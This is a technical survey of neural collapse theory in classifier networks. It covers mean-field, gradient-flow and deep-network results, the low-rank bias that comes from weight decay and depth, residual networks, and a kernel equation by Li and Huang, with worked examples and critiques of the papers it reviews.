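Wu and Mondelli prove NC1 for a network that never becomes balanced. It has an infinitely wide hidden layer, a linear layer that produces k ≥ C features, and a readout. The hidden layer's output is an average over its m units, and this 1/m scale avoids lazy training. This mean-field regime describes the layer by a probability distribution over its units' weights. The classes have equal size, and training uses the squared loss with weight decay on all weights. Training also adds noise to the hidden layer, with strength set by 1/β.

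A unit with input weights p and output weights a (a vector of k numbers) contributes aσ(p·x) to the features of input x, where σ is a smooth, bounded activation function. At a point where the gradient with respect to the hidden layer is zero, averaging over the units gives

Φ = −(1/(λN)) WᵀGQ,

where G = WΦ − Yᵀ is the remaining error and Q the N×N matrix of average products of the units' activations. (This leaves out a constant factor on the output, γ, which the proof also uses.) Whatever G and Q are, the features lie in the span of the readout rows. In the proof by Jacot and colleagues, balance provided this property, whereas here it follows directly from the zero gradient. Small loss then gives NC1 by the same argument as before.

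The noise prevents balance by spreading the output weights a over all k directions. If both layers have the same weight decay, λE[aaᵀ] − λWᵀW therefore equals I/β instead of zero at every stationary point. The noise does not affect the features, because the noise in a is independent of the activations and averages out over infinitely many units. In a finite layer, a small part of the noise would remain.

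The theorem also covers points where the gradient is small but not zero. The gradient must be well below 1/β², so weaker regularisation requires a smaller gradient. At β = 10⁴, which matches the weight decay of 10⁻⁴ in the paper's experiments, the gradient norm must be below roughly 10⁻⁸, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Gradient flow reaches such points if γ is large enough and the training inputs all differ from one another, and from zero, in at least one coordinate. Early in training, the flow stays near its starting point and the loss falls exponentially, much as in lazy training, which a large output scale also produces. Later, the loss plus its penalties can only decrease, so the loss stays of order 1/β. The gradient vanishes as time goes to infinity, so NC1 stays below any chosen level after some time, except during intervals of finite total length. The theorem does not estimate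 that time, whereas Jacot and colleagues give an explicit number of steps.

Two experiments support the claim that balance is unnecessary. In the first, Wu and Mondelli merged the MNIST digits into three classes by their remainder modulo 3 and froze the readout, which kept the network unbalanced. In the second, they trained on pretrained ResNet-50 features of images from three CIFAR-100 groups. On a scale where 0 means perfect balance up to a constant factor, the final imbalance was between 0.59 and 0.85 on MNIST and between 0.28 and 0.54 on CIFAR-100. NC1, the loss and the gradient still fell to low values in both experiments. The CIFAR-100 test is easier because pretrained features probably already cluster by class.

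Their result on test error requires stronger assumptions. For each class, some direction must separate its inputs from all others by a fixed margin, and training must first optimise the hidden layer with the readout fixed. Under these conditions, NC1 becomes small on the training set and the test error is at most of order log(n)/√n. The theorem shows that collapse and good generalisation can occur together, but not that one causes the other, because the same separation of the data produces both. It also requires extremely weak regularisation. With 1,000 training samples and a target of 0.1 for NC1, the formula sets β above 10⁴⁰, ignoring constants, and weight decay to 1/β, which is too weak to have an effect in a training run of any practical length.

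### Gradient flow without weight decay

Researchers disagree about whether collapse needs regularisation at all. Hong and Ling call it crucial, citing experiments in which networks without it fitted their data but did not collapse. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) cites Ji and colleagues, who saw networks collapse without it. The choice of loss may explain the difference, because training without weight decay stops under the squared loss once the fit is exact, as in the four-sample example, but never stops under cross-entropy.

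Min and colleagues analyse gradient flow on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and no regularization. The loss is cross-entropy, or the logistic or exponential loss when there are two classes. The inputs must be orthogonally separable, meaning that the cosine between any two inputs is positive if they share a class and negative otherwise. All weights start very small, and each hidden unit's input and output weight vectors have equal norm.

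Training then has two phases. In the first, the alignment phase, the weights stay small but rotate. This phase lasts for a time of order log(1/ε) when the starting weights have size ε. Each unit either turns towards the average input of one class or stops responding to any training input and stops learning. Because inputs from different classes have negative cosine similarity, a unit aligned with one class outputs zero on all the others, so features of different classes are exactly orthogonal from then on.

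The loss now splits into one separate term per class. Within a class, all the active units respond to every input, so the ReLU has no further effect and the network behaves like a two-layer linear network. Under cross-entropy its weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. The input weights of every active unit for class c end up parallel to the max-margin direction u_c, the unit vector whose smallest inner product with the inputs of class c is as large as possible. In the limit, and after rescaling, the features are

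φ(x) = s_c (u_c·x) g_c,

where s_c is a number and g_c a unit vector, both the same for the whole class.

The features of each class therefore lie on a ray, and the rays of different classes are orthogonal. As in the earlier example of such rays, the rescaled K has rank C in the limit, but NC1 fails unless u_c·x is the same for every input of a class. The theorem derives rank compression from gradient flow on actual weights, but in place of NC1 it proves a weaker property that Min and colleagues call directional collapse. The readout rows align with the centred class directions, which is a form of NC3. If all the s_c are equal, they form an exact simplex frame.

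Random starting directions satisfy the remaining conditions with high probability when there are two classes, but the assumptions are much stronger with more classes. Every hidden unit must start close to one class, and for ten classes its output weights must lie within about 19 degrees of that class's target direction. Much of the separation between classes is therefore present at the start. Min and colleagues note that one could arrange such a start by copying the initial weights from training samples and their labels, but ordinary random initialisation does not produce it.

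The inputs must also satisfy

(longest input/shortest input)² / (q p²) < 2C − 3,

where p is the smallest cosine within a class and −q the largest cosine between classes. Since C classes cannot all have pairwise cosines below −1/(C − 1), q is at most 1/(C − 1), and the condition forces p above 0.7. Any two inputs of the same class must then lie within 45 degrees of each other. Min and colleagues believe that the condition is an artefact of their proof.

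They tested the theorem on the MNIST digits 0, 1 and 2, which are approximately orthogonally separable after subtracting the average image. Approximating the raw images with their three leading principal components left a relative error of about 61%, compared with 0.2% for the trained features. Almost all the variation in the trained features therefore lay in three directions, the same as the number of classes.

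The theorem suggests that normalising the features to equal length would turn the rays into points. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 with a small ReLU classifier. Collapse strengthened considerably when they put RMSNorm before that classifier, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. They normalised before the last hidden layer rather than after it, so the test does not show that equal feature lengths were the cause.

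### Reaching collapse and describing it

| | Network and data | Loss and penalty | Proved for training | Proved only for certain solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and Ling | one or two hidden ReLU layers; conditions on dimension, noise or width | squared loss or cross-entropy; penalty on features | nothing | a collapsed optimum exists, with NC1 to NC3 |
| Jacot and colleagues | very wide first layer, at least two linear layers at the end | squared loss; weight decay | NC1 | NC2 and NC3, with many linear layers |
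| Wu and Mondelli | infinitely wide hidden layer, then two linear layers; distinct inputs | squared loss; weight decay and noise | NC1 | NC1 near any stationary point with small loss |
| Min and colleagues | one hidden ReLU layer; orthogonally separable inputs | cross-entropy; no penalty | rank C, orthogonal class directions, a form of NC3 | nothing further |

None of these papers proves that training an ordinary classifier leads to NC1, NC2 and NC3 together. *Towards Understanding Neural Collapse*, by Pan and Cao, also analyses solutions. It bounds how far a network must have collapsed if its loss is close to the optimum, using only the loss, the weight decay and the presence of batch normalisation in the last layer, but it does not show that training brings the loss that low.

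The proofs that follow training also give little indication of which datasets collapse further. In the theorems by Jacot and colleagues and by Wu and Mondelli, the inputs affect the constants and the time required, but NC1 becomes small for almost any training set, even one with random labels. Hong and Ling's conditions distinguish between datasets by dimension and noise, but they concern only whether a collapsed optimum exists. Min and colleagues come closest to predicting collapse from the data, because in their limit the spread left within a class is the spread of its inputs along the max-margin direction.

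## 2023–2026: Depth, and ranks below the number of classes

Weight decay compresses rank by removing the directions that separate samples of the same class, which neural collapse also requires. But collapse also requires the class centres to spread over C − 1 equally strong directions, and the pressure towards low rank can remove some of these too. Whether it does depends mainly on how many layers share the weight decay and how those layers are connected.

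### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Suppose the scores Z are a product of m matrices, Z = A_m⋯A₁, and each matrix has the penalty (λ/2)‖Aⱼ‖². Many sets of factors give the same Z, and an optimum must use the cheapest. Along a direction in which Z has singular value s, each factor supplies one number, and the m numbers multiply to s. The sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal s^(1/m), which makes it m·s^(2/m). Adding up the directions gives

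min (λ/2) Σⱼ‖Aⱼ‖² = (mλ/2) Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/m).

A standard theorem on matrix norms shows that misaligned factors cannot give a lower penalty. For m = 2, the penalty is the sum of singular values from the free-feature model. As m grows, s^(2/m) approaches 1 for every non-zero s, so the penalty comes close to counting the rank. With ten matrices, a singular value of 100 adds only 2.5 times as much to the penalty as a singular value of 1, so a few large singular values give a smaller penalty than many small ones.

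Cross-entropy allows a much lower rank because it requires the correct class to score highest but doesn't fix the scores themselves. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) studied free features followed by L weight matrices, including the readout, with no activation functions, so m = L + 1. They compared the simplex with an arrangement that places the classes in pairs, each pair at opposite ends of its own axis, which gives Z rank C/2.

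With one sample per class and a margin of 1, the simplex has C − 1 singular values of 1 and the pairs have C/2 singular values of 2, so the penalties are proportional to C − 1 and (C/2)·2^(2/m). The simplex has the smaller penalty for m = 2, but the pairs do for m = 3 with six or more classes and for m ≥ 4 with four or more. The pairs also have lower cross-entropy at the same margin, because the opposite class scores 2 below the correct one instead of 1. Collapse therefore cannot be the global optimum in these cases, and Garrod and Keating prove the same for odd numbers of classes.

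For four classes, the pairs form the north, south, east and west arrangement of Ji and colleagues. This arrangement is worse than collapse with a single readout but better with three or more weight matrices.

The rank can fall further, to 2, if the class centres are evenly spaced on a circle. Each centre extends farther in its own direction than any other centre does, so a linear readout still classifies correctly. But neighbouring classes are close together, so the features need large norms to keep the margin. The table gives the sum of sᵢ^(2/m) for ten classes.

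| Matrices in the product | Simplex, rank 9 | Pairs, rank 5 | Circle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.6 |

Garrod and Keating prove in general that, given enough layers, an arrangement cannot be optimal if its rank exceeds the smallest rank that classifies every sample correctly. That smallest rank is at most 2.

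### The squared loss: two classes and many

Under the squared loss, the outputs must approximate the one-hot labels, and the label matrix has C equal singular values, so linear layers cannot lower the rank below C without spoiling the fit. Jacot and colleagues could therefore use extra linear layers to prove NC2 for the squared loss, whereas under cross-entropy such layers work against NC2. ReLU layers make a lower rank possible again, because a ReLU can raise the rank of the features that pass through it.

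*Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* covers two classes and any number of bias-free ReLU layers on top of free features. At every non-zero global optimum, the samples of a class share one feature vector in every layer, and the two class means are orthogonal after every ReLU. The proof optimises one weight matrix at a time, starting from the readout. At each step the best value depends on the features only through their two singular values, so the objective splits into two identical problems, one per singular value. Both have the same unique solution, so the singular values are equal and the means are orthogonal.

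If the penalties are too strong, the optimum is zero. With three weight matrices, 5,000 samples per class and equal penalties, this happens when each penalty exceeds about 0.016.

Two classes are a special case because the rank cannot fall below two. Features after a ReLU are non-negative, so two class means on one line through the origin would point the same way. Without biases, the later layers' outputs would also point the same way and could not match the labels (1, 0) and (0, 1).

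Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, construct a low-rank solution with a lower loss than any collapsed one when L = 3 and C ≥ 10, or L ≥ 4 and C ≥ 6. With ten classes, each class is assigned a different pair of numbers from 1 to 5, such as {1, 2}. In the middle layers, its features have equal positive values in those two coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The ten classes therefore need only five dimensions, and C classes need about √(2C).

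The last hidden layer restores the rank. It has one unit for each pair, and the unit for {1, 2} gives weight −1 to coordinates 1 and 2 and weight +1 to the other three. Up to scale, its input is −2 for class {1, 2}, 0 for classes that share one number with the pair, such as {1, 3}, and 2 for classes that share none, such as {3, 4}. After the ReLU, the unit's output is nonzero only for the classes that share none. The ten-by-ten matrix of unit outputs by class has rank ten, so the readout can fit the labels.

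The last-layer feature kernel K therefore has the same rank as it would under collapse, but its non-zero eigenvalues are unequal. They are in the ratio 9:4:1, with multiplicities one, four and five, whereas collapse under the squared loss without a bias would give ten equal eigenvalues. NC2 fails in the last layer, while ranks below C appear only in earlier layers. By contrast, in the linear layers that Garrod and Keating studied under cross-entropy, K itself loses rank.

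Súkeník and colleagues prove that NC1 still holds in the last layer at every global optimum of their model. Suppose an optimum gave two samples of one class different features x and y. Keeping one sample per class would yield two optimal solutions of a smaller problem, with the same weights, that differ only in whether that class has the feature x or y. The gradient with respect to the readout is zero in both, and subtracting one condition from the other leaves axᵀ = byᵀ, where a and b are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. If x and y are not parallel, this is impossible unless a and b are zero, and the paper rules out the remaining cases. So the bias toward low rank supports the collapse of each class to a point and conflicts only with the even spread of those points.

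### What gradient descent finds

Súkeník and colleagues trained the free-feature version with ten classes, four weight matrices, layers of width 30 and penalties of 0.004. Gradient descent reached a lower loss than any collapsed solution can. The middle layers had ranks between 5 and 8, and a few runs reached the pair construction. In a ResNet-20 with a four-layer ReLU head, trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the features entering the head, the ranks were 5 or 6.

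With ordinary weight decay on all parameters and a five-layer head, the third layer of the head had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST, and NC1 held throughout the head. These runs used weight decays of 0.08 and 0.04, compared with 0.0005 in most of the 2020 experiments. On CIFAR-10, the low rank appeared only when weight decay was high. Weaker weight decay and wider layers led to neural collapse more often, even though it has a higher loss than the low-rank solutions.

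Garrod and Keating offer two reasons why training still reaches collapse. First, when λ is small, some collapsed solutions are stationary points with no direction of downward curvature, so gradient descent can settle there. Second, the r directions that a layer uses can rotate within its d dimensions without changing the output, which leaves about r·d free parameters per layer. For large d, the family of parameter settings that produce collapse therefore has about (C − 1)/r times as many dimensions as the family for a solution of rank r.

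Counting dimensions does not measure how many starting points lead to each solution, and Garrod and Keating call this part of their explanation heuristic. In their simulations, the share of runs that ended in collapse did rise with width and tended to rise as λ fell.

### Low rank without weight decay

Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied gradient flow under cross-entropy in the same linear layers without the penalty, and still found a bias towards low rank. As with a single readout, any limiting direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin at a given total size, so the comparison in the table still holds. Collapse remains a local optimum, so the outcome depends on the initialization.

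To see how the start matters, they returned to the Hadamard starting points that Garrod and colleagues had used in 2025 for a single readout. While the strengths aᵢ of the contrasts are small,

daᵢ/dt ≈ aᵢ^(2L/(L+1)).

For L = 1 the exponent is 1 and all strengths grow at the same relative rate, but for L > 1 larger strengths grow relatively faster. With L = 3, by the time a strength that starts at 0.002 reaches 0.1, one that starts at 0.001 has reached only 0.0065, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 15. The low rank is established before the loss has fallen much. The simplex direction becomes stable only when the strengths add up to more than (C − 1)(L − 1)/(L + 1), a threshold that rises with depth.

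Greater width has the opposite effect and favors a higher final rank. As with a single readout, small random weights in very wide layers start the scores moving almost exactly along the simplex, because the random matrices scale all contrasts nearly equally. Nearly equal strengths diverge slowly, so the network can pass the threshold before the gap matters. The proof covers only the initial velocity, but in simulations the final rank rose with width, as predicted.

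The same trends appeared in a ResNet-20 with a ReLU head. With a single readout, the effective rank of the average class scores was close to C − 1 = 9. It fell with the depth of the head, more strongly on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and generally rose with its width. Among 45 networks trained on MNIST, those with lower rank tended to do worse on test data. This fits the geometry of low-rank solutions, which gain confidence from longer features but have smaller angles between classes.

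### Residual connections remove the cost

The penalty on rank arises because plain layers need nonzero weights just to pass a direction on. A residual block adds its output to its input, so it passes everything on even when its weights are zero. The minimum total squared weight needed to multiply a number by 10 is about 105 across 100 plain layers, but only about 0.054 across 100 residual layers that each multiply by 1 + x, where x is the layer's weight.

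Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, turn this into a theorem about whole networks, including their inputs. They consider networks with layer normalisation, which gives every feature vector the same length, and with one weight matrix in each residual block (in a transformer, in each feed-forward part). As the number of blocks L grows, the weight-decay penalty needed to map the training inputs to any chosen features falls like 1/L. The objective then reduces to the loss plus the penalty on the readout. This is a free-feature model with features of fixed length, and its optima are collapsed. All global optima of the full network therefore approach collapse, at a distance of order 1/√L up to logarithms.

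The theorem covers cross-entropy and the squared loss with balanced classes. It requires the training inputs to be distinct or, for transformers, each context to determine the next label, which is not the case in ordinary language data. With two weight matrices per block, as in most transformers, each block in the example multiplies by 1 + x², and the total squared weight no longer vanishes. The proof then needs weight decay that shrinks with depth, and the paper gives a dataset for which collapse fails if the decay does not shrink.

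The proof constructs a network that moves the training samples one at a time, with a separate group of blocks for each, so the network is far deeper than those in use. The proof also concerns global optima and does not show that training finds them. To check moderate depths, Súkeník and colleagues trained ResNets and transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, for 5,000 epochs each. The measures of collapse improved with depth, although the IMDB results include only the runs that converged.

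The theorem is consistent with the 2024 counterexample, whose low ranks arose in plain layers, including plain layers placed on top of a residual network. Garrod and colleagues note that most networks in the 2020 study had residual connections and that VGG, which has none, collapsed least. They suggest that these connections may partly explain why collapse is so common, but no experiment here isolates their effect.

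### Collapse from layer to layer

Collapse also develops gradually through the layers. He and Su found that at the end of training, each layer reduces NC1 by about the same factor. They called this a law of data separation, and Gawade and colleagues later derived a decrease of this kind from their kernel equations. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) analyses deep linear networks, in which successive layers further compress each class and separate the classes.

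Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, connect the collapse of one layer with the rank of later weights, a link first published under the name neural rank collapse. At a stationary point of a loss with weight decay, the weights of layer l satisfy

λW_l = −(gradient of the unpenalised loss with respect to W_l).

This gradient is an average of one rank-one matrix per sample, which depends only on the sample's label and its features in an earlier layer. If every class has collapsed to a point in that earlier layer, only C different matrices occur, so W_l has rank at most C. If the classes are only tightly clustered, one can expand the gradient around each class mean. The first-order terms cancel, because deviations from a mean average to zero, and the remainder is proportional to the within-class variance. This gives

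distance from W_l to the nearest matrix of rank at most C ≤ (M/λ) × within-class variance,

where M bounds the second derivatives of the gradient.

The bound holds for nonlinear networks and does not need NC2 or NC3. It weakens as λ shrinks, unless the variance shrinks at least as fast, and M is hard to estimate in a large network. Collapse in an early layer implies low rank in later layers, but the bound does not explain the early collapse. In a four-layer network trained on ten Gaussian clusters, Zangrando and colleagues found that the weights came closer to rank ten as the clusters tightened and as λ grew.

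Their second theorem shows that NC1 in every intermediate layer is optimal for networks that fit the labels exactly with the smallest weights. Its conditions exclude the ranks below C on which the 2024 counterexample depends, and they leave the first layer without a penalty. A further theorem shows that, when layers are as wide as the number of training examples, there is a path from almost any exact fit to a collapsed optimum along which the objective never increases. It does not show that gradient descent follows such a path.

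### Projection onto the gradient outer product

None of these penalty arguments identifies an operation that removes the within-class spread as data pass through a layer. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, propose one. For a predictor f, let Jᵢ hold the gradients of its C outputs with respect to the input xᵢ, one column per output. The average gradient outer product is

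M = (1/N) Σᵢ JᵢJᵢᵀ.

M is large along input directions that change the predictions and zero along directions that never do. Multiplying the data by M^(1/2) therefore shrinks variation that does not affect the predictions.

To test the idea without backpropagation, Beaglehole and colleagues used the Deep Recursive Feature Machine, which builds a network one layer at a time. At each layer it fits a kernel regression to the labels, computes M for that regression, multiplies the data by M^(1/2) and applies a random, untrained nonlinear map. After 18 layers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the centred and normalised feature kernel was close to that of a simplex frame. Multiplying by M^(1/2) produced all the improvement in NC1, while the random map made NC1 worse.

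A linear predictor f(x) = Bᵀx shows why this works. Its gradient is B everywhere, so M = BBᵀ. If it fits the labels exactly, the inner product of two samples after multiplication by M^(1/2) is

xᵢᵀMxⱼ = (Bᵀxᵢ)·(Bᵀxⱼ) = yᵢ·yⱼ,

and the feature kernel turns into the label kernel in one step. For kernels that are nearly linear, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the distance to the label kernel shrinks by a constant factor per layer, down to a small error. They assume linearly independent inputs, which requires a dimension at least as large as the number of samples if collapse is to begin in the first layer.

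They also ask which kernel is best for ridge regression when the kernel can be chosen along with the fit. Suppose the kernel must have non-negative entries and ones on the diagonal. For a kernel K and ridge penalty κ, the minimum of the objective over fits is κ times the sum over classes of y_cᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹y_c, where y_c is the label column of class c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term is at least n²/(y_cᵀKy_c + κn). No entry of K can exceed 1, so y_cᵀKy_c is at most n², and each term is at least n/(n + κ). Equality requires every same-class entry to be 1 and every other entry to be 0, so the label kernel is the unique optimum. The low-rank alternatives of deep plain networks do not arise here, because there is only one regression and the fixed diagonal stops the features from growing.

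The evidence from trained networks is less direct. Beaglehole and colleagues took the singular value decomposition W = USVᵀ of each weight matrix in fully connected layers and measured NC1 after each stage. In networks trained from small initial weights on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, most of the fall in NC1 came from SVᵀ, and the ReLU contributed little. WᵀW determines SVᵀ up to signs and rotations, and earlier work found that WᵀW resembles the gradient outer product at the same layer. The average correlation between WᵀW and the gradient outer product was 0.74, both for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for a fully connected network on MNIST. The chain rule accounts for part of this correlation, because it puts a factor of Wᵀ on the left of every gradient, which confines the outer product to the row space of W. The measurements show that the weights remove more within-class spread than the ReLU does,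 but not that the gradient outer product caused this.

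## January 2026: A kernel equation driven by the labels

The arguments about depth compare finished solutions or successive layers. In January 2026, Li and Huang returned to a single readout on free features and followed the feature kernel K through training. For the squared loss, they derived a differential equation that contains only K, the labels and the two penalties. The equation gives a bound on the rank of K at the end of training, a formula for each eigenvalue, and the rate at which the eigenvalues grow or shrink.

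### The equation

Li and Huang start from the objective J(W, Φ) of the background section, with λ and μ both positive. Like Han and colleagues on the central path, they assume that the readout W is always optimal for the current features. This is reasonable when the readout learns much faster than the features, because λ > 0 gives J a single minimum in W, which W then approaches exponentially fast. The approximation becomes exact over any fixed time interval in the limit of an infinitely fast readout. Most training runs use one learning rate for all layers, but Han and colleagues found that the readout in real networks lagged only slightly behind its optimum.

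A small change in an optimal W does not change J to first order, so the gradient with respect to Φ is the same as if W were constant. Gradient flow therefore gives

dΦ/dt = WᵀRᵀ − μΦ,

where R = Y − Ŷ holds the remaining errors. Differentiating K = ΦᵀΦ and using WΦ = Ŷᵀ gives

dK/dt = RŶᵀ + ŶRᵀ − 2μK.

The same equation holds for cross-entropy if R stands for minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. For the squared loss, write S = (K + λI)⁻¹. The best readout then gives Ŷ = KSY and R = λSY, and the equation closes:

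dK/dt = λ(S YYᵀ S K + K S YYᵀ S) − 2μK.

The labels enter only through the label kernel YYᵀ, and the last term shrinks all of K at the same rate. Each of the two products in the label term has rank at most C, but their sum can have rank up to 2C unless K and YYᵀ share eigenvectors, so Li and Huang's description of the whole term as having rank at most C does not hold in general.

The objective never increases along the flow, so the features stay bounded. Li and Huang prove that each run converges to a single limit. They call this limit unique, but it can depend on the starting point. For example, a run that starts at Φ = 0 stays there.

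### At most C directions, but only in the limit

At a steady state dΦ/dt = 0, and therefore

Φ = (1/μ) WᵀRᵀ.

At every stationary point of J, stable or unstable, Φ has rank at most C because W has only C rows, so K does too. This result does not depend on the squared loss or a fast readout, because the condition on Φ is the same however quickly W has learned.

Li and Huang also prove the bound from the kernel equation, which adds some information. At a steady state under the squared loss,

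RRᵀK + KRRᵀ = 2λμK.

If a vector v of sample weights satisfies Rᵀv = 0, then multiplying the kernel equation by vᵀ on the left and v on the right gives 0 = 2λμ vᵀKv, so Kv = 0. The kernel therefore keeps a contrast between samples only if the network still makes an error along it. The penalties guarantee that some error remains.

The bound alone does not imply NC1. In classification, the free-feature model already gives both the bound and NC1 because each sample's penalised loss is strictly convex. The theorem is therefore more informative about regression, where every sample may have a different target.

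The theorem also concerns only the limit of infinite time. Substituting the best readout into the feature equation gives

dΦ/dt = Φ(λS YYᵀ S − μI).

The solution is Φ(t) = Φ(0)G(t), where G(t) is an N×N matrix that is invertible at every finite time. Multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change the rank, so the rank of K stays constant throughout training. Rank compression in this flow therefore means that eigenvalues become small, and how small they get depends on how long training lasts.

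### The eigenvalues

Suppose that K and YYᵀ share eigenvectors, and let k and σ be their eigenvalues along one of them. The matrix equation then splits into separate equations for single numbers:

dk/dt = 2λσk/(k + λ)² − 2μk.

Setting the right-hand side to zero gives either k = 0 or (k + λ)² = λσ/μ. Li and Huang combine the two cases into

k = λ(√(σ/(λμ)) − 1)₊,

where the subscript + replaces negative values by zero. A direction survives only if its label eigenvalue σ exceeds λμ.

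With one-hot labels, the non-zero eigenvalues of the label kernel YYᵀ are the class sizes. If every class has n = 100 samples and λ = μ = 1, K has eigenvalue k = √100 − 1 = 9 in each of the C label directions and zero in all others. K is then 0.09 YYᵀ, so the inner product is 0.09 between samples of the same class and 0 between samples of different classes. The output for the true class is k/(k + λ) = 0.9. In general it equals 1 − √(λμ/n), so the fit depends on the two penalties only through their product. The effective dimension Tr K(K + λI)⁻¹ is 0.9C, or 9 for ten classes.

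Classes of different sizes get different eigenvalues. With λ = μ = 1:

| Class size n | Eigenvalue of K | Output for the true class | Same-class entry of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The class with one sample meets the condition n ≤ λμ, the threshold noted earlier for the free-feature model, so it vanishes from the kernel. The formula also follows from that model's penalty on the singular values of the outputs. Under the squared loss, the penalty lowers each singular value of the label matrix by √(λμ). Here it lowers 10 to 9, and the ratio 9/10 is again 0.9.

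Li and Huang point out that strong directions scale like √σ, so the learned spectrum is more even than the label spectrum. This holds far above the threshold. The label eigenvalues for the classes with 100 and 4 samples differ by a factor of 25, while their kernel eigenvalues differ by a factor of 9, not the 5 that a square root would give. For a class just above the threshold, the kernel spectrum is less even than the label spectrum.

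They also interpret the threshold as a noise filter. With balanced one-hot labels, however, every label eigenvalue equals n whether the labels are correct or random, so the threshold treats both the same way.

An appendix of the paper gives a different threshold, λ²μ. Its derivation omits the readout penalty from the objective, obtains a cubic equation, and replaces it with a simplified flow. With λ = 10, μ = 1 and σ = 50, the main text gives k ≈ 12.4, while the appendix gives zero. Minimising J directly confirms the main text's result.

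### Steady states that are not minima

The formula assumes that K and YYᵀ share eigenvectors. Li and Huang prove this for global minimisers of the objective, using a trace inequality for matrix products, and then assert that the flow reaches such a state. Under the squared loss, every steady state has this property. The two stationarity conditions, λW = RᵀΦᵀ and μΦ = WᵀRᵀ, make both ŶYᵀ and YᵀŶ symmetric, so K commutes with YYᵀ.

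But the eigenvalue k = 0 always solves the equation, so a steady state can lack any of the label directions. Suppose ten classes have 100 samples each, λ = μ = 1, and K's only nonzero eigenvalue is 9, along the vector that weights all samples equally. All samples then have the same feature vector, and the network gives every class an output of 0.09 for every input. The flow does not change this state, even though the network has learned nothing about the classes.

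Such a state is unstable because even a tiny component along a missing label direction grows. The formula therefore describes only the minima of J. The other stationary points are the strict saddles of Zhou and colleagues, and a training run that passes close to one can stay near it for some time.

### How fast the directions separate

While k is much smaller than λ, the equation for one direction reduces to

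dk/dt ≈ 2(σ/λ − μ)k.

Label directions therefore initially grow at rate 2(σ/λ − μ), while directions with σ = 0 decay at rate 2μ throughout. For n = 100 and λ = μ = 1, these rates are 198 and 2. Near its final value, a label eigenvalue converges at rate 4μk/(k + λ), which is at most 4μ.

Fitting and compression can therefore happen on very different time scales. Suppose n is still 100 and λ is still 1, but μ is lowered to 0.001 and k starts at 0.01. The output for the true class reaches 0.9 after about 0.33 units of time, while a within-class eigenvalue takes ln(100)/(2μ), or about 2,300 units, to fall by a factor of 100. In this model, as in the network with an extra linear layer that Jacot and colleagues analysed, collapse happens in the terminal phase because weight decay is slow.

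These rates assume shared eigenvectors from the start. This holds approximately for very wide random features, whose kernel is close to a multiple of the identity, but not for ordinary features. The bound in the free-feature section does not need this assumption and gives the same figure. Under that bound, the squared distance between two samples of the same class falls at rate 2μ or faster.

### High rank at small weight decay

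The rank theorem holds for every μ > 0, but a figure in the same paper appears to contradict it. Li and Huang plot the effective rank of a learned representation with ten classes against μ. The rank stays high when μ is small and drops abruptly to about ten at a larger value. They attribute the drop to λμ exceeding the strength of the variation within classes. But within-class directions have σ = 0 in the label kernel, so the formula removes them at any positive μ, without a threshold.

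Finite training time is a more plausible cause. Take ten classes of 100 samples, λ = 1, and a kernel that starts as the identity matrix, so that all 1,000 eigenvalues equal 1. After 1,000 units of time, which is 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the equation gives:

| | μ = 0.0001 | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 990 within-class eigenvalues | 0.82 | 0.14 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
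| Each of the 10 label eigenvalues | about 570 | about 310 | 99 |
| Eigenvalues above one millionth of the largest | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Participation ratio | 13 | 11 | 10 |

A strict count of eigenvalues falls from 1,000 to 10 as μ increases tenfold, although the steady state has rank 10 in every column. The fall looks sudden because the within-class eigenvalues shrink by a factor of e^(−2μT) over a run of length T, which looks like a step when μ is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

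The participation ratio, however, is close to ten throughout, because the label eigenvalues have grown so large. It would be high only in a much shorter run, such as one lasting a single unit of time, when it is still about 320. Finite time therefore explains the figure if it is based on a strict count of eigenvalues or on a short run, but the paper does not report how long the run lasted. A longer run would show whether finite time is the cause. If it is, training ten times longer should move the drop to a value of μ about ten times smaller (from roughly 0.0044 to 0.0004 in this example), whereas a true threshold at a fixed λμ would not move.

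### Weight decay in a real network

Li and Huang acknowledge that features in a real network are not free variables and that weight decay acts on the parameters θ. By the chain rule, decay of strength λ on all parameters changes the features by −λ(∂φ/∂θ)θ rather than −μφ. They conclude that real decay is always uneven across directions and depends on the architecture.

The conclusion goes too far, because under gradient flow weight decay shrinks all features at the same rate in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying all the weights in the L layers below the readout by a positive number c multiplies the features by c^L. Differentiating at c = 1 gives (∂φ/∂θ)θ = Lφ, so the rate is Lλ. The paper's example, a trained readout on fixed features, contains an error. Li and Huang find that decay multiplies the outputs by the sample kernel, but the outputs are linear in the readout weights W, so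 shrinking W by one per cent shrinks every output by one per cent. Decay becomes uneven in networks with biases, normalisation layers or residual connections, and with optimisers such as Adam that rescale the update for each parameter.

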